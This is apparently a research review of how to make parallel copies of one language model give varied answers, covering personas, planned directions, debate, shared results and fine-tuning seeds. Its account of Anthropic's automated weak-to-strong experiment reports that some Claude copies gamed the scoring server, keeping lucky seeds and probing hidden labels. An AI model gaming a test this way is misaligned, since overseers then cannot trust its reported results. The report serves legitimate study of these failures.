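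The copies' first ideas are the most direct evidence that they start from the same place. Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew ten copies at random and counted how many categories of goal, need and form their first ideas covered. The minimum is 3, when all ten ideas share one goal, one need and one form. Groups of ten people averaged 14.29. Without personas, copies of GPT-4o averaged 8.71 and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol only 4.22, so ten copies of the newer model begin with nearly the same product. Ordinary personas raised these averages to 14.05 and 13.05, a larger gain for the model whose copies had been more alike.

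Within a single copy's list, however, personas reduced variety, perhaps because a copy that plays a birdwatcher keeps returning to birds. Without a persona, each further idea from GPT-4o added an average of 1.02 new categories to the list, the same rate as for people. With an ordinary persona, each added only 0.88. Revising the titles first raised the persona figure to 1.07, which is why combining personas with revision produced the widest range of ideas. When 83 people followed the same revision procedure, their ideas did not become more varied.

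These experiments measured how varied the product ideas were, but not their quality. They also only partly support the comparison with human knowledge. A persona changes only which knowledge a copy uses first, and the copy still has the rest, whereas a real birdwatcher may know nothing about software.

### Choosing personas that are far apart

If a persona works by moving the starting point, an operator might get more variety by choosing personas that are far apart. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking Homogeneity*, using Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Their program calculated an embedding for each persona description in a large pool and chose the set whose two closest members were as far apart as possible. In a second version, a language model first invented new personas, and the program kept those in sparsely occupied regions of the embedding space. It repeated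 these steps before choosing the set.

A set of personas chosen to be widely separated differs from a representative sample. Suppose a pool contains 90 office workers, five farmers, a diver, a monk and three athletes. A representative set of five would be mostly office workers, while a widely separated set would include the monk and the diver.

In one test, a model generated 25 uses for each everyday object, such as a tin can. The uses fell into about seven categories without personas, eight with random personas and eleven with the invented ones. Another language model rated their creativity at 2.72 without personas, 2.96 with random ones and 3.10 with the invented ones. Choosing personas carefully rather than at random accounted for about 70% of the gain in categories, but less than 40% of the gain in rated creativity. Usefulness fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08.

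The method also worked on open-ended requests from the collection by Jiang and colleagues. The Vendi score expresses the variety in a set of answers as an equivalent number of entirely different answers. For 50 answers to a request, it was 1.39 without personas, 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with the invented ones. The invented personas therefore doubled the variety, but it was still very low for 50 answers. In a third test, the model had to list ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. Random personas made no difference, with a score of 89.15 compared with 89.13 without them. Playing a monk or a diver can bring to mind different uses for a tin can, but it doesn't help the model judge which nouns are unrelated.

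The distance between two persona descriptions is only a rough guide to how different the resulting answers will be. Across 14 ways of choosing the set of personas, the spread of the personas correlated with the spread of the answers at 0.40 for the everyday objects, with a margin of error that includes zero, and at 0.55 for the open-ended requests. More convincing evidence of a link comes from twelve comparisons in which Moon and colleagues switched from a representative set to a widely separated one and kept everything else the same. The answers became more varied in all twelve.

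In the object test, a prompt designed to encourage creativity, with no persona, led to more categories than the invented personas did, although the uses were less practical. Adding the invented personas to that prompt raised the number of categories per use by a further 15%. Yao, by contrast, found that an instruction to consider diverse perspectives was nearly useless. The tasks may explain the difference. A tin can has obvious uses that a model can recognise and avoid, but it is less clear what a model should leave out when told to consider diverse perspectives.

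### A thousand personas and two thousand people

A simulated population can cover a wide range and still be unlike a human one, because people also combine their traits in many different ways. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of variety using 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, from age, country and politics to hobbies and physical appearance. Eight models filled in a personality questionnaire once as each persona, rating 44 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

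The researchers treated each real or simulated person's 44 ratings as a point in 44-dimensional space and measured three properties of the resulting cloud of points.

Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the simulated people reach. The researchers draw a ball around each real person, just large enough to include a fixed number of their nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one simulated person.

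Uniformity shows whether the simulated people are spread evenly or gathered in clumps. It compares the distance from random spots in the space to the nearest simulated person with the distance from simulated people to their own nearest neighbours:

H = (sum of distances from random spots) / (sum of distances from random spots + sum of distances from simulated people)

If the points are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is about 0.5. H approaches 1 when the points form tight clumps, because most random spots are then far from any point.

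Complexity estimates how many independent directions people vary in around a point. Doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions, so d can be estimated from how fast the number grows. A cloud of points can have high Coverage but low Complexity if it forms a long thread that winds through most of the balls without filling any of them.

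| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

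Qwen3-4B had the best Coverage, but its Complexity was only half that of people. This means that doubling the search distance would multiply a simulated person's neighbours by about 160, compared with about 20,000 for a real person. MiniMax-M2-Her's population lies almost entirely outside the human range, despite its excellent scores on the last two measures. The model also followed its personas poorly. Introductions it wrote as the same persona differed almost as much as those it wrote as different personas, so most of its variety was random.

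As Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, Coverage and Complexity rose only slightly and the clumping got worse. Yao found a benefit from adding personas, but Yao compared small groups with one another, while Xiao and colleagues compared large populations of personas with real people.

Part of the low Complexity may come from the persona descriptions, which set each of the five personality traits to low, neutral or high. A real statistician may be cautious about data but reckless about deadlines, and nothing in the label "high caution" would lead a model to make that exception. More detailed descriptions might help, but they probably wouldn't fix everything. When Qwen3-32B took on the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, its answers still fell into separate clusters.

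The models also exaggerated the traits, though less than Xiao and colleagues' comparison with humans suggests. In Qwen3-32B's population, personas with a high level of a trait scored an average of 13.7 standard deviations above those with a low level. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations between human groups, but those groups were not chosen for being high or low on the trait. If one splits a bell curve into thirds, the average of the top third is about four standard deviations above that of the bottom third, measured by the spread within each third. Every model that followed its personas closely had a gap of more than six.

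Training models to play characters did not make the populations more like human ones. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on characters from literature, its Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and 83.7% of its answers were the neutral "3". Similar fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-32B's Coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, built from the same Qwen model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had a higher Complexity of 6.8 but a Coverage of only 0.38. These models learned to stay in character, which doesn't require a thousand characters to differ from one another as people do. The result covers two starting models and two training methods, so it doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a source of variety.

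How varied a model appears also depends on the task. Each persona rated 131 moral dilemmas. On 17 of them, Qwen3-4B, which had covered human personalities best, gave the same rating under all 1,144 personas. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had done badly on the questionnaire, had the highest Complexity of any model. But a persona's political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings on any model.

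These findings may be compatible with those of Deng and colleagues, whose personas matched people. Deng and colleagues counted how many combinations of categories a set of ideas reached, which is closer to Coverage than to Complexity, and the simulated populations came nearest to the human one on Coverage. An open request for products also allows more varied answers than a five-point scale does. Most of the models that Xiao and colleagues tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Larger models may combine traits in more human ways, although the larger Qwen3 models did no better than the smallest.

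### Do different personas make different mistakes?

When a request has no right answer, a new idea or opinion adds something simply by being different. The evidence that personas lead copies to make different mistakes is much weaker than the evidence that they lead copies to give different ideas and opinions.

*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 copies of a small Qwen model, 50 for each of 24 personas. The personas combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities. Each copy rated how positive or negative 50 photographs of urban scenes looked, on a five-step scale from −2 to 2.

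On average, 87% of the copies with the same persona gave a photograph the same rating, which is unsurprising at a temperature of 0.1. Changing the persona had small effects. Low-income personas gave an average rating of −0.32 and high-income personas −0.04. Conservative and progressive personas differed by 0.10, while male and female personas both averaged −0.18. The persona explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, though this is partly because the photographs differed so much.

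All 24 personas shared one clear error: they chose the two extreme ratings too often. Human raters chose them 35% of the time, the model without a persona 65% to 66%, and the copies with personas 78%. So the personas increased a bias the model already had. This is what one would expect if a persona changes a character's attitudes but every character perceives things in the same way.

The ratings without a persona also agreed better with the human ratings. da Silva and colleagues scored the agreement from 0 to 1, giving each rating category equal weight. On the five-step scale, the score was 0.433 without a persona and 0.309 with personas, even though there were only five answers per photograph without a persona and nearly 1,200 with personas. When the model only had to decide whether a photograph was negative, the score was 0.862 without a persona and 0.807 with personas. These scores are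 uncertain because they are based on 50 photographs.

The comparison also put the personas at a disadvantage. The prompt without a persona included an instruction to be impartial, which may have encouraged moderate ratings. The human ratings were the majority choice of five raters, so a copy that faithfully imitated a minority view would score lower. The lower agreement is therefore weak evidence that personas damage judgement. The personas' shared tendency towards extreme ratings is stronger evidence, because no group as large and varied as the human raters rated the scenes that way on average.

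A research team would more often use expert personas, such as a statistician or a chip designer. An expert label may help if the model would otherwise answer like a less careful author. But post-training already pushes an assistant to give the best answer it can, and the label adds no knowledge, so there is little reason to expect it to make factual answers much more accurate. The label could still change which questions a copy gets wrong.

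Average accuracy can't show whether a persona changes what a copy thinks, because two copies can have the same score but get different questions right. Suppose a copy without a persona and a copy playing a statistician each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If they get the same 70 right, the persona has probably changed only the tone. If each gets ten right that the other misses, they answer 80 correctly between them. Random sampling also makes copies differ, so an experimenter would need to compare that total with the total for two copies without a persona. If those already answer 78 correctly between them, the persona has added only two.

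The persona experiments provide even less evidence about methods. Their tasks, such as giving an opinion on social norms, inventing a fitness product or finding a use for a tin can, don't require a method that might fail. A nurse takes a patient's vital signs before anyone chooses a treatment, so a copy playing a nurse might ask for a timing profile of the slow training run before suggesting a fix. Or it might recommend lower precision and change only its tone.

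## What happens when copies get different starting points and information?

A persona gives a copy no new information about a problem, but an operator can give different copies different facts. If one of the ten copies working on the slow training run received a timing profile, it would see the idle chips and could recommend fixing the data supply, whatever its persona.

Copies can also start from different partial results or work on different parts of a problem, as Carlini's agents did once each compiled different files of the Linux kernel. Copies with identical weights can supply separate evidence if they have read or tested different things, as happened when Bara gave them several source documents instead of one.

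Splitting up information leaves each copy with less of it. If ten copies each receive one of ten log files and only one file shows the idle chips, nine copies will miss the problem, and someone has to notice that the tenth has found it. Giving a copy a starting direction, such as "look at how the data reaches the chips", avoids this drawback because it doesn't take away any information.

### Nine copies on one research problem

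In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic report from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how starting directions affected nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A model with half a billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, with some errors. A model with 4 billion parameters then had to learn from those labels and outperform its teacher.

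The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the accuracies of the two models, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Each copy had its own isolated workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. It could post findings to a forum that all nine copies read, upload code to a shared store, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Each copy received a different starting direction. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers suggested that one copy use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and that another consider giving some training examples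 more weight. They kept the directions vague on purpose and left everything else to the copies.

After five days and 800 total hours of work, the copies reached a score of 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The comparison favors the copies because they could invent new methods and ask the server for a score as often as they liked. Some copies abused this access by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result, or by working out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

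A second team of nine copies, which received no directions, provides a more useful comparison. They quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69. The directed team scored roughly 0.3 higher with the same model, tools and forum.

To measure how varied the research was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the copies were working on:

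H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of copies in each family. If nine copies work on nine different families, H is 3.2 bits. If eight of them work on self-training and one on something else, H is 0.5 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally popular families that would be just as varied, which is 9 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The entropy of the undirected team collapsed early as its copies crowded into a few families, among them self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out. Differences in wording can't explain this, because the families describe what a method does.

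This is stronger evidence than the persona experiments, since it connects a difference in approach to a better result on a problem where methods can fail. But there was only one team of each kind, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was luck. The directions may also have helped because they were hints from an experienced researcher, regardless of variety. A suggestion to use interpretability tools, for example, might help a copy even if all nine copies received it. A third team whose copies all received the full list of directions would have separated the effect of the hints from the effect of dividing them among the copies.

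Vague directions worked better than detailed plans. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the copies that worked from this pool made much slower progress. The pool concentrated on a few directions, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and copies that had committed to them wasted time on them when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues report these patterns from development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

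The gains were also partly specific to the test. With its settings retuned, the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, but the second-best made results worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the copies' leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment according to the technical report, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the production model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. Anthropic also notes that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score. In most research, somebody would have to judge which of the nine copies' directions was working.

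### A follow-up in which different starts did not help

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 copies the more familiar task of training small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Each team of five copies read a shared survey of earlier research. Each copy then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and posted the model's score to a shared forum and leaderboard.

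The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. They compared 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction, and the two sets had similar results. This comparison tests whether human guidance helps, but not whether variety among copies does, because every copy in a guided team received the same idea.

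A further experiment on jailbreaks did test the effect of varied starting ideas. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without any human idea, seven in which all five copies started from the same human idea, and seven in which each copy started from a different one. All three kinds of team made similar progress. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

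The different ideas made the early research more varied. The entropy across eight families of methods began at 1.9 bits in teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits in teams with one, equivalent to 3.7 and 2.8 equally popular families. But this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were close to 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families, so even five copies that had started from five researchers' ideas were nearly all working on the same kind of method.

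| | Wen and colleagues, April 2026 | Chen and colleagues, August 2026, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per team | 9 | 5 |
| Different starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human ideas |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Did the variety last? | Yes | No, it was gone within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | About 0.3 higher | None found |

Part of the April gain may have been chance, because the experiment had no repeats. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same set-up in a separate test, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure. Still, a gap of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale is large, and two differences between the experiments could explain why only one found a benefit.

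One difference is how firmly the copies were held to their starting points. The August instructions told each copy to implement the human idea faithfully first, but allowed it to abandon the idea if another method clearly won. All five copies also consulted the same leaderboard before every proposal, so any method that scored well early would draw the other copies toward it. The April copies shared their findings too, but their different directions still kept them from converging.

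The other is how good the copies' usual choice was. In the August experiments, one established recipe dominated the research on several of the problems. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the copies proposed had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach published in 2023. If the usual recipe is close to the best one, a team loses little by converging on it. In April, the family that the undirected copies converged on was apparently a poor one to settle for. Copies can also switch to a better method together. On jailbreaks and one other problem, they switched from imitation to preference training partway through, once preference training scored higher.

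So different starting points probably help when the copies' first choice is mediocre and something keeps them from drifting back to it. Neither experiment tested this directly. To test it, a researcher would need to give the same team of copies some problems where the default method is good and others where it is bad, and vary how long each copy had to keep to its direction.

In one variation, the researchers pushed copies to be different throughout the run. A copy could train a method only if another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged that a researcher who knew the literature would find it surprising. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the scoring used the same kind of judgement as the filter. The target models' benchmark scores were higher with the filter on sycophancy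 and about the same on power seeking. But the filter did not make the methods consistently safer. In a separate audit with new conversations, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also tracked variety, measured as entropy, over the ten main runs. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of the run, which they describe as the exploratory phase. But entropy stayed at about half its maximum throughout the run and fell only slightly, so a change in variety can't account for the slower progress afterwards. Early progress is usually easier regardless of how a team works.

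### Planning the directions first

Writing a new direction for each of a thousand copies would take operators a lot of work, but a model may be able to supply the directions itself. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for very short stories, advertising slogans and new uses for everyday objects. Each set contained 150 answers from separate calls to one model. In one condition, the model first planned five broad directions for the task, then produced 30 answers for each direction.

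The researchers compared this with two other ways of encouraging variety. The first was an instruction to make each answer stand out from others a model might give. In the second, copies wrote ordinary answers, then each saw its own answer and those of one or two other copies and had to write something different. The table shows how much each method increased the average embedding distance between answers in a set. The planned-direction and peer-answer methods both included the instruction to stand out.

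| Model | Instruction to stand out | Five planned directions | Seeing other copies' answers (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Planning spread the answers at least as widely as showing copies one another's work, and it used fewer tokens. For GPT-5.4, planning used 1.6 times as many tokens as plain requests, while letting each copy see two others' answers used 3.7 times as many. Automatic quality scores did not fall, and mostly rose.

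Ibrahim and colleagues also divided the embedding space for each task into regions and measured how evenly the answers covered them. On average, about seven answers from the planned sets covered the regions as evenly as all 150 answers to the plain request. With only the instruction to stand out, it took about 18. These figures suggest that most of the plain answers fell into a few regions, but they depend on the embeddings and on how the researchers drew the regions, and they don't show how many of the plain answers were useful.

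In another condition, all 150 copies saw the same three examples from an earlier set and had to avoid them. This improved coverage of the regions less than half as much as planning did. The copies need different instructions because, when they all avoid the same three ideas, they can all choose the next most obvious one.

In the example of the slow training run, a plan might list arithmetic, memory, data supply, communication between chips and the training schedule as directions to investigate. Splitting ten copies evenly would assign two to the data supply, where the problem is, even if a copy would rarely choose to look there unprompted. The model only has to name the right direction, which is much easier than choosing it over the others. If it can't, splitting the copies evenly among five wrong directions doesn't help.

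PlanSearch, a method from 2024, applies the same principle to programming by giving each attempt a different plan before it writes any code. The possible gain is largest when a model rarely chooses the plan that works. Suppose only one of five plans can solve a problem, the model picks that plan 2% of the time, and a program based on it is correct half the time. Each ordinary attempt then has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 10%. If the ten attempts are divided equally among the five plans, two of them use the right one and the chance rises to 75%. If the plan the model usually picks already works, the same division would waste eight of the ten attempts on other plans.

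Planning may have worked here, even though Claude's pool of research ideas in the April experiment was so repetitive, because the model wrote all five directions in one answer. Doing that had also made GPT-4o's product ideas more varied. It also helps that slogans and stories don't have to hold up when tested, as research ideas do, so a direction that sounds different is enough to make a slogan different.

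Asking copies to work in different languages is another easy way to vary their starting points. Japanese text comes largely from different authors than English text does, so a copy working in Japanese could draw on different examples and methods. But after translation, the answers might differ only in wording.

### What copies lose by reading one another

Different directions make copies differ at the start, but most teams of agents then exchange messages. In multi-agent debate, a common arrangement, several copies answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Debate is meant to improve answers, and researchers have mostly judged it by the accuracy of the result. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead studied how debate affects variety.

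The researchers ran groups of five copies of a small open model, either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B, on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical puzzles and creative writing. After two rounds of debate, another copy of the same model picked the best answer. They repeated the debate on each question and used the Vendi score to measure how varied the chosen answers from five debates were. For comparison, they had a copy pick the best of five answers from copies that had never read one another's work.

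Within a debate, the copies' answers became more alike from round to round, but the effect on the final answers was smaller. For scientific ideas, debate lowered the Vendi score from 2.58 to 2.47 with Qwen and from 2.66 to 2.44 with Gemma. Across all eight combinations of model and task, the drop ranged from zero to about 8%. Debate also improved the answers. A larger model graded Qwen's scientific ideas at an average of 74.0 points after debate, compared with 67.2 without it.

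Nguyen and colleagues present a proof that variety within each debate is necessary for variety between debates. This is too strong as a general claim. If the five copies in every debate adopted the answer of one randomly chosen member, they would all agree, but separate debates would still differ as much as separate copies do. Variety between debates falls when the copies move towards whichever answer was already the most common.

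Suppose nine copies in ten would recommend lower precision for the slow training run, and one in ten a timing profile. In 41% of groups of five, at least one copy would recommend a profile. If the group follows its majority, it recommends a profile less than 1% of the time, so discussion nearly always eliminates the best idea. If instead the copies can recognise a good argument for an idea they would not have had themselves, a single dissenter can persuade the other four, and the group recommends a profile 41% of the time.

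The researchers also slowed the convergence in two ways. They gave each copy a different mode of thinking to keep throughout the debate, such as logical analysis, analogy or practical evaluation, and showed it only the two answers whose embeddings were furthest from its own. Together, these changes raised the Vendi score for scientific ideas to 3.04 with Qwen and 3.51 with Gemma. Quality stayed about the same as in ordinary debate on most tasks, although Qwen's scientific ideas lost 2.5 points. When people compared sets of answers to 40 questions, they judged those from the modified debate more varied for 35, so the gain wasn't just an artifact of the embeddings.

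What the copies read affected how varied their answers were. In a test with Qwen on scientific ideas, copies that read the two answers most like their own had a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 2.75. The score was 2.88 with two random answers and 3.04 with the two most different ones. Giving copies personas from different fields made their answers more varied at first, but the answers then converged about as fast as those of copies without personas.

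These results seem to conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose copies also read one another's answers but became more varied. The instructions probably explain the difference. Debating copies use the other answers to improve their own, so they adopt what they read, whereas Ibrahim's copies had to produce something unlike what they read. The same message can make copies more alike or more varied, depending on what the operator tells them to do with it.

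### Sharing results without sharing plans

Copies that can't communicate may repeat each other's work. If one copy spends a day finding that lower precision shortens each step only from 1.0 seconds to 0.8, the other nine should not each have to spend a day finding the same thing. Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from one team working on sycophancy. Its best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for a team that kept both. This is only a hint that sharing helped, because there was one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues tried several ways of passing findings between copies and got the best performance when every copy could freely browse all the findings in its own workspace.

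The kind of information copies share may matter as much as the amount. Sharing a measured result, such as the 0.8 seconds, confirms something or rules it out for every copy, while sharing a proposal or a ranking encourages copies to imitate whatever is currently ahead. An operator could have the copies post failures and measurements immediately but keep their plans private for the first few days, or let each copy see the leaderboard only after it has properly tested its own direction. The experiments described here don't show which of these would work best, because they compared teams that shared nearly everything with teams that shared nothing.

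The same tension affects memory. A copy that keeps notes on its own experiments builds up a context that no other copy has. Trammell expects continual learning to make copies differ in a similar way, through their weights. In the August experiments, each copy started every round with a fresh session but carried forward a file of what it had tried and how each method had scored. The copies mostly converged anyway, although the researchers did not test them without the files. Separate memories may add little variation if the copies choose their own experiments, since copies with the same habits will tend to choose similar ones and then remember similar things. Notes are more likely to keep copies different if the operator gives each copy different experiments.

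## Can fine-tuning and training seeds make one model into several different ones?

Separate notes make copies differ only while the notes are in their contexts. Fine-tuning puts the difference into the weights, so it can make an unlikely method the most likely one. In the earlier example, "Profile" was the least likely first word. If further training on well-diagnosed slow runs raised its score from 0 to 3, its probability at a temperature of 1 would rise from 9% to 67%, and most fine-tuned copies would start by looking for where the time is spent.

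Whether fine-tuning turns copies of one model into different models depends on what the copies learn from. If a developer trains ten copies on the same examples, the copies differ only in their training seed, which sets the order of the examples. Whether the seed alone can produce ten different models depends on how training changes the weights.

### Why runs from one starting point stay close

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. After each small batch of examples, a program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each place is one setting of all the weights. Training from scratch starts at a random place on high ground, with many valleys within reach. Fine-tuning starts on low ground, where the earlier training ended, and usually doesn't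 go far.

Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a model called Laya four times on the same 2,818 examples with different training seeds, then measured how far apart the weights ended. Laya has 421 million weights and answers a multiple-choice question in one pass. One run moved the weights by 0.44% of their overall size, and two runs typically ended 0.47% apart.

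To find out whether two runs ended in the same valley, researchers test the models on the straight line between them. If the runs have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the model a fraction α of the way along has the weights (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)]

where L is the loss. If the barrier is about zero, the runs lie in one connected region of low loss, called a basin, and a model with the average of their weights works about as well as either.

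Averaging the weights of two models can work when the weights are close together, but it usually fails when they are far apart. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that computes a · b · x, and suppose the right answer is 6x. The settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) are both correct, but their average, (3.5, 3.5), computes 12.25x. The settings (2, 3) and (2.1, 2.86) are close together, and their average computes about 6.01x. Large networks also have many different weight settings that compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output.

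In 2020, Frankle and colleagues split the training of one network into two runs that saw the examples in different random orders. When they split it after a short unstable period at the start, both runs ended in the same low-loss basin. The same year, Neyshabur and colleagues found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained network generally share a basin too. Wortsman and colleagues applied this finding in 2022 by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned versions of one model. The result, which they called a model soup, was often more accurate than the best single version.

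Laya behaved roughly as this work predicts. Along the line between the weights of two seeds, accuracy dipped by at most 0.7 percentage points. Averaging the weights of all four seeds produced a model that scored 0.3 points above their mean accuracy, a difference that could be chance. A company can therefore replace the four models with one without losing accuracy. This is discouraging for someone who wants four different models, because runs that can be averaged this way have probably learned much the same thing.

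### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

The clearest test of training seeds comes from neuroscience. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, which takes in video, sound and text, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the television series *Friends* and several films. They trained 15 versions that differed only in the seed.

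They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA uses

W + BA

instead. The matrix A squeezes the input into a few numbers, 16 in this case, and B expands them again. Training adjusts only A and B, which here had 8.9 million entries in total.

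Ying and colleagues compared how training with each seed changed the original model, from its weights to its final predictions. A similarity score of 1 means that two seeds led to the same change, and 0 means that the changes were unrelated.

| What changed | Average agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|
| The weights | 0.026 |
| The output of a single adapted part | 0.151 |
| The model's internal features after one layer | 0.355 |
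| The features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| The features used for the prediction | 0.860 |
| The prediction | 0.934 |

The nearly unrelated weight changes in the first row are very weak evidence that the 15 models learned different things. A starts with random values that hardly change during training, so any two seeds will have nearly unrelated weight changes whatever they learn. Each seed's A reduces the input to a different set of 16 random mixtures, and its B learns to use them. Training scores only the prediction, so it pushes every seed towards the same predictions without constraining how the model computes them.

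The predictions themselves were even more alike than the last row suggests, because that row leaves out everything the seeds had in common before fine-tuning. The part of each prediction unique to its seed was about a tenth the size of the whole prediction and had essentially no correlation (−0.003) with the measured brain activity. Averaging about 12 seeds removed nearly all of this noise, and more seeds brought no further gain.

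Training the versions on different parts of the data helped no more than changing the seed. When two versions shared 44% of their training data instead of 99%, the correlation between their errors barely changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of every error comes from noise in the brain scans, which all the versions share. On the same task, adding versions with a different pretrained model, or a different final stage for turning features into predictions, still improved the group after adding more seeds had stopped helping.

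Laya's seeds look less alike because Khan and colleagues counted the individual answers on which they differed. Two seeds that each got 92.6% of the English questions right chose different answers on 8.3% of all 1,065 test questions, and the average pair of seeds differed on 9.5%. Laya doesn't sample at random, so two copies with the same weights would have agreed every time, and these differences therefore came from the seed.

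The difference between seeds was still modest. If models this accurate made unrelated mistakes, two of them would disagree on at least 22% of the questions. A disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error correlation of at least 0.58, so by the effective-number formula any number of seeds would be equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent models.

The two studies are compatible, because a tiny difference in scores can change which answer a model chooses. If one seed gives two options scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the scores are nearly identical but the top answers differ. Random sampling already makes copies of one chatbot give different answers when scores are this close. If most disagreements between seeds are of this kind, training a separate version for each copy would add little variation. An experimenter could check this by comparing the disagreement between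 two seeds with the disagreement between two samples from one seed.

Seeds can differ more on problems that the training data doesn't cover. In one of Laya's tests, the researchers swapped the names of the options so that each was next to the wrong description, and the model had to go by the description. The plain training examples didn't prepare it for this. One seed got 37.1% right and another 44.8%, a gap well outside the margin of error. New research problems also lie outside the training data, so seeds might matter more there than on ordinary benchmarks. But scoring eight points apart on an odd question format is very different from having different ideas about how to do research.

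### When training runs part ways

Training from scratch is different. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made two identical copies of an image-recognition network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Any later difference between the two therefore had to come from that change.

At the start of training, changing a single weight sent the two networks into different basins. A similar change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, it took a change about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. A better matching method might still align them, though. Two networks trained from scratch with different seeds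 usually start from different random weights, so they have even more opportunity to diverge.

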